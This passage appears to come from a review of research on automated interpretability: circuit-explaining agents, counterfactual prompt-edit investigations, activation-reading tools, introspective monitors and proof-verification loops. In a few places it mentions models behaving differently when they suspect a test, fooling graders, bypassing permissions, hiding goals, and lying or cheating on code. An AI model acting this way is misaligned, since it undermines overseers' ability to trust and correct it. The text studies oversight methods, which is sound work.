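The researchers also ran SAIA on two widely used models: CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and YOLOv8, which detects objects in street scenes. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crossings to detect pedestrians and on certain viewing angles to detect bikers. Dependencies like these are plausible. *UNBOX* (2026), which describes a method that uses only a classifier's output probabilities, reports a similar one in a classifier that focused on background vegetation instead of the flower when identifying daisies.

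No one knows which attributes CLIP and YOLOv8 actually depend on, so Li and colleagues checked SAIA's conclusions on real photographs. They selected photographs with and without each attribute and compared the average scores.

| Model | Concept | Generated images, with / without attribute | Real photographs, with / without attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
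| CLIP | Scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP | Wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8 | Biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences were in the predicted direction. CLIP's differences were smaller on photographs than on generated images, and the one for wine glasses almost disappeared, while YOLOv8's were larger on photographs. The photographs are a useful held-out test because SAIA had formed and checked its conclusions largely on generated images. But they may differ in other ways. For example, people at crossings might be closer to the camera or less hidden by cars, and either could raise YOLOv8's score. A better test of whether the crossing itself matters would be to replace it with plain road in the same photograph and leave the pedestrian unchanged.

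## Explaining the parts of a known circuit

SAIA had access only to a classifier's scores. When a language model's weights are available, researchers can also study what each part of the model contributes to a task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here Mary. Across many such sentences, GPT-2 small rates the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

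A model like this processes text in layers, and each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads. An attention head assigns a weight to each token so far and carries forward information mainly from those with the highest weights. Each layer also has an MLP, a block that processes the information at each position separately. A circuit is the set of parts responsible for a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does most of the work in three steps:

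1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also has backup name movers, which take over only when someone disables the regular ones.

Activation patching, a counterfactual test, is the main tool for finding out what a part does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations of one part, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites that part's activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, the part carries information about the landmark. The test can't detect parts that handle what the two prompts have in common, such as both being in English.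 It can also miss an important part if a backup compensates for the change.

### An agent that tied with a one-shot system

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of circuits that researchers had already located. The agent studies one part at a time, starting from 20 example prompts. It can check where an attention head attends, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which converts a part's output into the words that output makes more likely. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and designs experiments to choose between them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per part.

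For one name-mover head, the agent tried sentences with other verbs, such as "talked to", and sentences about companies instead of people. It concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting, and does so for human names but not for companies.

The researchers ran the agent on six published circuit analyses. GPT-5 judged each explanation by matching it to one of the functions described in the original paper. For comparison, a one-shot system gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools, including patching between randomly chosen prompts, and had it explain each part in a single pass. The two systems did about equally well, and neither consistently matched the published analyses.

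This tie does not show that refinement is useless. The agent chose its own experiments, but the one-shot system also had results from a fixed set, and no condition lacked experiments. The fixed set may have been good enough to leave the agent little to add, as the ready-made examples were for some functions in *FIND*.

The scoring was also coarse. One of the six circuits predicts that a war's end year will be later than its start year. Its paper describes only two functions, finding the start year and comparing years, so an explanation can match the right one with very little detail. The agent's finding about companies couldn't raise its score either, because the judge only had to recognise the head as a name mover. The agent also got no credit for testing its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence, which the one-shot system couldn't do.

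### Mistakes in the published answers

An agent can also lose points for a correct answer when the published one is wrong or incomplete. One paper describes a head in Pythia-160M, another small model, as a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is still a strong tendency, and the original label was about the Mary-and-John task, so the label is incomplete but not necessarily wrong for that task.

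They found a clearer problem in a circuit that keeps track of which object is in which box. The published analysis assigns 40 heads to a group that fetches the right object. Only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to that object in more than half of 500 examples, and one did so in 2% of them. A system could therefore describe such a head accurately and still fail to match the published function.

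### Remembering the answer

Claude had also memorised at least one of the circuits. When the researchers asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run experiments, it named the original paper and listed heads by layer and number. Its list included all 16 heads from five of the six groups used in the test, with only two wrong additions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

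This would have been easy to overlook because, during its analyses, Claude never said it recognised the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and still made mistakes. It didn't recognise the box circuit even when asked directly, but it guessed a mechanism broadly similar to the published one. Memory and guessing could help both systems, which would make it harder to see any difference in how well they used experiments.

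Memorisation can affect any test that asks an agent to replicate published work. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) considers such tests especially vulnerable because the papers are probably in the models' training data. Agents with web access may also find the answer during the test. The problem persists in newer systems. *Mechanist* (2026), for example, evaluates an interpretability agent by having it reproduce 16 recent papers.

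Researchers in other fields have tried to measure the effect:

- In *ReplicationBench* (2025), agents replicate results from astrophysics papers. When the researchers took away the ability to run code and made the models guess, they measured memorisation rates below 9%.
- *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes asking a model for a study's effect size without giving it the data. The researchers flagged studies where the answer was close to the published figure, and their results were largely robust to this check.
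- *FIRE-Bench* (2026) compares papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. After allowing for difficulty, it reports no consistent advantage on the older papers, though the samples were small.

These results are less reassuring for circuits because a model may well guess which of six functions a head performs, whereas it is unlikely to guess an astrophysical measurement exactly.

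### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results it received on the Mary-and-John task. They shuffled each result, for example by reassigning a head's attention weights to the wrong tokens, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The noise level α ranges from 0, where the results are intact, to 1, where they are completely scrambled. Both systems' accuracy hardly changed at lower values of α but fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7.

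The experiment rules out that Claude was only reciting the paper, since scrambling the results would then have made no difference. Memory may still have helped. Claude's instructions were to rely only on experimental results, so it could have followed heavily scrambled results even though they contradicted what it remembered, and still used its memory to interpret clean ones.

The flat part of the curve is also ambiguous. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the right name. At α = 0.7, that name still gets at least 24%. The shuffled share may be larger on any one prompt, but it falls on different tokens from prompt to prompt, so the real pattern could still be visible across ten prompts. Claude may have detected that pattern despite the noise, or it may have filled in the missing parts from memory.

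### Swapping heads

The researchers also devised a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swapped the weights that control where each head attends, and separately swapped the weights that control what it passes on. They used the average of the two changes in output as the distance between the heads.

Claude had sorted each circuit's parts into groups by function, so the researchers could check whether heads in the same group were close together. If *a* is a head's average distance to the others in its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

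(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score is close to 1 when a head fits its group well and negative when the head is closer to another group. The table gives the average scores for five of the circuits and leaves out the sixth, which has only one group of heads.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
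| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems grouped heads much better than chance, but usually not as well as the published analyses. The agent did better on the first two circuits and the one-shot system did better on the other three, though most of the margins were small compared with the variation between runs. So even when the scoring didn't use human answers, letting the agent choose its experiments had no clear benefit.

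The swap test solves only part of the problem. Claude could still score well by remembering the published groups. A system could also sort the heads correctly but describe every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

### Circuits with known answers

A better test would use circuits that no model has read about and whose workings the researchers know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, with 84 small networks. Each is based on a short program, such as one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Software turned each program into a network, and further training made the weights more natural without changing what each part does. The programs therefore provide ground truth for all 163 parts, much as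 the planted dependencies did for SAIA. The researchers left out two versions of the Mary-and-John task because models might remember the answer.

Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), works on one part at a time:

1. It writes and runs code to observe the part's activity without changing anything.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the part does.
3. It designs an intervention, such as activation patching, runs it, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. An ambiguous result should count against it.
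4. If the hypothesis fails, the agent proposes another, knowing what it has ruled out. It can try up to three per part.

In the "x" network, HyVE found that one part's output was very different for "x" than for other letters, and hypothesised that the part detects "x". It then replaced the part's output for an "x" with its output for another letter. The swap produced about 97% of the change expected if the part carried that information, so HyVE accepted the hypothesis.

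At the end, HyVE assigns each part one of five roles and describes what each part does and what the whole circuit computes. Two LLM judges score the descriptions, giving half marks for partly correct ones, and the lower score counts.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role (%) | Description score (%) | Correct overall task (%) | Code runs without errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 46 | 63 | 52 |
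| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 58 | 75 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 59 | 83 | 80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67 | 25 | 25 | 62 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because the agent knows whether it is studying an attention head or an MLP. Two of the roles occur only in attention heads and the other three only in MLPs. Always choosing the most common role for each kind of part would be right for 104 of the 163 parts (64%), without any experiments. The description scores are more informative, and the best was only 59%.

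### What validation added

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without step 3, so it kept its first hypothesis for each part. That hypothesis was still based on real data, because HyVE observed the part first. The table shows each score without and with validation.

| Model | Correct role (%) | Description score (%) | Correct overall task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70 → 74 | 45 → 46 | 60 → 63 |
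| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 → 79 | 51 → 58 | 65 → 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 → 76 | 53 → 59 | 69 → 83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 68 → 67 | 24 → 25 | 24 → 25 |

Validation clearly helped Claude and Gemini. Each got about ten more roles right, and their role scores varied by only about a point when the researchers repeated full runs on 31 of the circuits. GPT-5.4's gains were small enough that some could be chance, and Qwen gained almost nothing. This is better evidence for refinement than the tie in Haklay and colleagues' study because the answers are known and memory is unlikely to help. As with SAIA, though, part of the gain may come from more attempts.

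The overall-task scores rose most, but they are the weakest evidence about the parts because HyVE also sees examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs. It is told to trust these examples if they conflict with its account of the parts. A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, shows how much examples can reveal about the overall task. On the same 31 circuits, Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model (76.7%), but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. HyVE did better on roles and descriptions.

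### Where validation failed

On a sample of 17 parts, a human rater found that the observations fully supported all but one of the first hypotheses from each of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. Most problems came later. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed, often because of errors in handling arrays of numbers. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were weaker. When no hypothesis passed within three attempts, HyVE kept the last one as a tentative explanation.

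Some tests were too weak to catch errors of detail. In the "x" network, one head calculates the running fraction by attending equally to all previous positions. One of HyVE's descriptions was that the head attends mainly to the positions with an "x". One proposed test was to replace the head's output with an average and see whether the network's answers changed. The answers would change whichever description was correct, so the test could show that the head matters but not how it works.

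*SAEScientist-Bench* found a similar weakness in agents that study features. The agents nearly matched experts at distinguishing a concept from similar ones, but were much worse at using features to steer what a model writes.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using ten parts involved in adding three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the best description score on the benchmark, got only one right and seven wrong. It often described a part as causing the answer because the part's output pointed towards the answer, even when removing the part made no difference. Ten parts are too few to rank the models reliably, but the results show that success on the small networks may not carry over to naturally trained models.

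In one of Claude's ten cases, validation corrected a mistake. Claude first hypothesised that a head was a main route for carrying the third number to the end of the sum. Disabling the head had no effect on accuracy, so Claude proposed that it was a backup for two other heads. It then disabled all three, and accuracy fell well below its level with only the other two disabled. The researchers found the same effect in their own experiments, where accuracy was 41% without the two stronger heads and 12% without all three.

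## Explaining odd chatbot behaviour by editing prompts

Circuit studies explain what the parts of a model do, but someone who gets a strange reply from a chatbot usually wants to know what in the prompt caused it. An explanation of the reply implies what the model would have done with a different prompt, so anyone who can run the model can test the explanation by editing the prompt.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this standard counterfactual simulatability. An explanation meets the standard if a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In one real case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, then answered that pork belly is not hard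 to find there.

On yes/no questions, people who relied on explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted the models' other answers correctly about 80% of the time. How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated (0.012) with how accurately it predicted those answers.

### How CHIVE investigates a reply

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply this standard to behaviour that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

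1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the yes/no question for every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour after the edit.
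4. A judge reads the experiments and scores from 1 to 10 how well they support the investigator's explanation. The researchers' tests use only investigations that average at least 8 over five readings.

An investigation costs about $2. In one, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, was asked to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The table shows what happened when the investigator edited the prompt.

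| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error (%) |
|---|---|
| Original, with parameters named max and min | 87 |
| Parameters named a and b | 3 |
| Parameters named a and min | 17 |
| Parameters named max and offset | 7 |
| Parameters named range and offset | 20 |
| Parameters named upper and lower | 57 |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93 |
| Comment added on what each parameter does | 73 |
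| Request to find bugs added | 43 |

The investigator concluded that the names max and min together suggest a range, and that this overrides the arithmetic Gemma has just done correctly. The renaming experiments support this well. The investigator had also considered whether the surrounding code caused the errors, but the error rate without that code rules this out.

### Why the explanations are not the answer key

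Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of edits as ground truth, but not the written explanations, even when the judge has approved them. They expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out an important cause.

The report on randomNum lists as refuted the idea that Gemma avoids mentioning bugs to stay helpful, because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. "Refuted" is too strong, since that request halved the error rate. The request may have overcome a reluctance to criticise the code, or it may only have made Gemma check its arithmetic, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

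The judge's approval is also limited evidence, because the judge in the test runs was Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that wrote the explanation, and the two may share blind spots. A measured effect doesn't depend on the investigator's understanding. If the investigator had renamed the parameters for a bad reason, the error would still have fallen from 26 responses to 1. The measurement does depend on Sonnet reading each response correctly, but that is a much narrower task than judging an explanation.

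The researchers turned each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the claims in between. The gap is useful because two samples of 30 responses can easily differ by 13 points by chance. The false claims are hard to spot because each comes from a hypothesis the investigator thought worth testing.

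The researchers then removed claims with vague mechanisms, claims whose edits changed several things at once, and claims that failed when an agent redid the edit from its description. About one in eight failed that repeat test, so even measured effects can depend on the exact wording of an edit. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained.

### Can tools that read activations help?

The main test was whether interpretability tools help someone predict the effect of an edit. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the prompt and response (the transcript) along with a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. It did this either with the transcript alone or with one of three tools:

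- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it together with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the description.
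- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at a position, with their labels.

The predictor could use its tool up to five times. It could only read activations, because changing the prompt or the activations would have come close to running the experiment itself. The table gives each predictor's AUROC on the Gemma claims. AUROC is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

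| Predictor's information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript, and two made Gemini much worse. Allowing more tool calls, showing more positions or switching to another target model made no real difference. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool made no real difference either.

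The tools did change predictions. The paper's percentages imply that Opus with the NLA disagreed with Opus without it on about 170 claims, and was right on about 70 of them and wrong on about 100. If we treat the NLA as a review of the transcript-only predictions, it corrected about a fifth of the wrong ones and made about a tenth of the right ones wrong. Because roughly 73% were right to begin with, the first rate would have had to be nearly three times the second to avoid lowering accuracy.

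Most of these changes were towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. AUROC hardly changed because it depends only on how the predictor ranks the claims, and a general shift towards "no effect" leaves that ranking much the same.

### Descriptions without causes

According to Karvonen and colleagues, this result arose because the tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. They had an LLM judge search the NLA's output on 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The judge found a statement that the edited part caused the behaviour for only three claims (0.6%). Looser hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its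 AUROC by just 0.001, because the transcript already contained most of the information in them.

In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor using those descriptions attributed the choice to xqc's fame and wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. The transcript-only predictor identified that setting as the only place the name appeared and correctly leaned toward predicting that changing it would matter.

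The NLA helped in another case, where Gemma had misread a piece of code produced by a decompiler as a trick to stop the compiler optimising it. The NLA's descriptions of the passage repeated this idea and never mentioned decompilers. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code.

The same kinds of tool had done well on models trained to hide something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with NLAs outperformed the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. A secret can stand out because it shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and the activations represent many such parts.

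Better tools might still find the link. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes current oracles as prone to hallucination and vagueness. The sparse autoencoders came with automatic labels from Neuronpedia, and such labels are often wrong.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) suggest in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that a model's activations may also hold little information about what it would have done with a different prompt. They showed a model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. They then tested whether a judge could tell from the NLA's description if the mark was the cause. Scores rose early in training and then stopped improving, even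 when the NLA received activations from more layers and earlier positions.

### Is this what the tools are for?

Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without an interpretability tool, by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. Samuel Marks, a co-author of the paper, writes in a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* that the test is fair and lowered his opinion of the tools, but that he had most hope for them where rerunning the model is hard. For example, a model might avoid seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test. Checking this would require a version of the scenario that seems real to the model, which can be very difficult to build.

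Such cases may be getting more common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its transcripts reveal less about how it reached an answer.

The behaviours in CHIVE are also simpler than the ones that matter most for safety. Many are coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Karvonen and colleagues accept that a model may represent behaviour such as fooling a grader more clearly, but they don't find the tools' failure on simple behaviour encouraging. They point out that statements about what a model believed often imply a prediction. For example, the claim that a model "viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed permissions it considered off limits. They recommend treating causal claims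 based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence".

Another defence of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses for people to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked this on four case studies from the NLA paper, including a model that answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The descriptions came from people who already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if a model can list the right cause without a tool, the harder problem is picking it out from the other guesses, and CHIVE tests this.

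### Training models to predict the effect of edits

A model can also learn about its own behaviour from the experiments. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, each to read one of its own transcripts and answer yes or no to a claim about an edit. The larger model had run its own investigations, so its training data didn't depend on a stronger investigator.

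They then tested the models on hints, which were not used in training. In one set of questions, a user asked whether someone had behaved badly and added their own opinion. The other set used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with hints such as a professor's supposed answer. The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's error rates, and guessing would score 50%.

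| Model | Hint | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 reading the transcript (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50 | 87 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU cue | 50 | 65 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50 | 56 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | MMLU cue | 59 | 72 | 80 |

Training helped in all four cases. On new CHIVE claims, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus, which had no special training and read only the transcript.

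This need not involve self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models seem to have learned general patterns in the target's behaviour.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. It trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, partly on data made with CHIVE's method. On tests for sycophancy, lying, cheating on code and similar behaviour, the observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907, against 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper takes as evidence that the observer benefits from access to its own internals. But both scored well below the outside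 model, which was not trained on this data, so they may simply have been poor monitors.

### Asking a model why

A yes/no prediction is useful only to someone who has already thought of the right edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write full explanations, using the investigators' reports as examples. On the hint questions, they counted an explanation as accurate if it cited the hint when the hint had changed the answer and left it out otherwise. The larger model's accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus at 64%. The smaller model learned to cite the hint almost regardless of its effect. It cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed its answer and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

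On new CHIVE cases, the researchers had other models use the explanations to predict the effects of edits. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The explanations resembled the investigators' reports in form, with specific edits and confident predictions, but the predictions were often wrong.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had better results with 18 models that received no such training. The models made yes/no judgments from short lists of attributes, such as whether a patient with a given age and cholesterol level has heart disease, and explained each one. Other models then predicted the judgment for a case that differed in one or two attributes. If *A*₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

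(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It ranged from 11% to 37%. With only a few attributes, an explanation that names the important ones covers most of what could change, whereas a long prompt contains many more possible causes.

Even in this simpler setting, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

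## Mathematical proofs checked by models and by software

A mathematical proof explains why a statement is true, and each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. Checking a proof requires no experiment, so a model could in principle do it just by reading. But a long proof has many steps where an error could go unnoticed, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the steps leading to it are valid.

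Several research groups write and check proofs in a loop. A generator drafts a proof, a verifier lists its errors and gaps, and a reviser uses the list to repair the draft. The verifier and reviser repeat these steps until the verifier approves a proof or the system runs out of attempts. One model can play all three roles in separate calls. If it does so without outside tools, the loop is a form of intrinsic self-correction, which mostly failed on simpler maths problems in earlier studies.

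### The loop on olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students with six problems, each of which calls for a full proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, ran a loop on the 2025 problems without web search, code or other tools:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour above reaching an answer and tell it to report partial results instead of guessing.
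2. The model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its reasoning limit of 32,768 tokens in step 1, so this step also gives it room to finish.
3. A verifier prompt has the model check every step and list problems without fixing them. A critical error, such as 2 + 3 = 6, invalidates everything that depends on it. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks support, so the verifier assumes it and reads on.
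4. The model can then review the list and delete false alarms.
5. The model revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times and rejects one that keeps having serious problems.

Huang and Yang looked at a random selection of first drafts and found their quality "pretty low", but they didn't score them. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests, had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick its best. It also tested the loop on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition (IMC), a contest for university students.

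| Model | Contest | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | IMO | 31.6% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | IMO | 21.4% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | IMO | 38.1% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | IMC | 57.7% | 94.5% |

The IMO baseline already benefits from repeated attempts, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain. But Huang and Yang also ran their loop several times per problem, with no fixed limit, so the two columns don't reflect equal effort. The IMC result is stronger evidence because MathArena produced both scores.

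The low starting scores help explain why review worked here. If about 32% of solutions start out right, review raises accuracy as long as the share of wrong solutions it fixes is more than about half the share of right solutions it breaks.

Huang and Yang observed that their verifier seldom missed critical errors and that running it again would very likely catch any it had missed, but they didn't measure its accuracy. Repeated runs wouldn't help with errors the model consistently misses. Requiring five passes can also reject correct proofs, since a correct proof that passes each check 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time.

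### Training a verifier and checking its reports

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to verify proofs rather than just prompting one to do it. They had noticed that a model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

Mathematicians first scored a set of model-written proofs. A complete proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score. If the true score is *s* and the prediction is *s*′, its reward is

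1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it invented the problems it lists. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It rates whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by that rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the training reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to satisfy the meta-verifier.

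The generator then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward is

0.76*R*ᵧ + 0.24*R*𝓏

where *R*ᵧ is the verifier's score for the proof and *R*𝓏 measures how accurate the self-assessment is. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits the flaws and nothing if it claims the proof is complete. Admitting an error therefore pays better than bluffing, and fixing it pays best. Unlike SCoRe, the training method that Kumar and colleagues tested, this one needs no answer key.

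In the last two rounds of training, models also replaced the experts who labelled new proofs. The system generated many verifier reports on each proof, kept those the meta-verifier confirmed, and labelled the proof correct if no genuine problem was found. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, although a flawed proof would have entered the training data as correct if every report missed the flaw.

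On 91 contest-style problems, the model's first drafts scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. To test revision, the researchers used harder problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist and let the model revise each proof until it gave itself a perfect score or reached a limit on attempts. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt, with no revision, to eight. The proofs that the model rated highest also scored well above the average, so its self-assessments were informative. But the team's own verifier did the scoring in both tests, and the model had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier.

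The contest results came from a much larger search, and human experts graded them. The model started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reports on each proof, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. It solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the top human scored 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it usually identified genuine flaws in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier works on contest problems. The scores don't show how much revision contributed, because the search also selected from a large pool of proofs.

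### Aletheia and research problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the loop to research mathematics. Feng, Trinh and colleagues built its generator, verifier and reviser on Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel (*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, 2026). Web search greatly reduced invented references, but Aletheia still sometimes cites a real paper for a result it doesn't contain.

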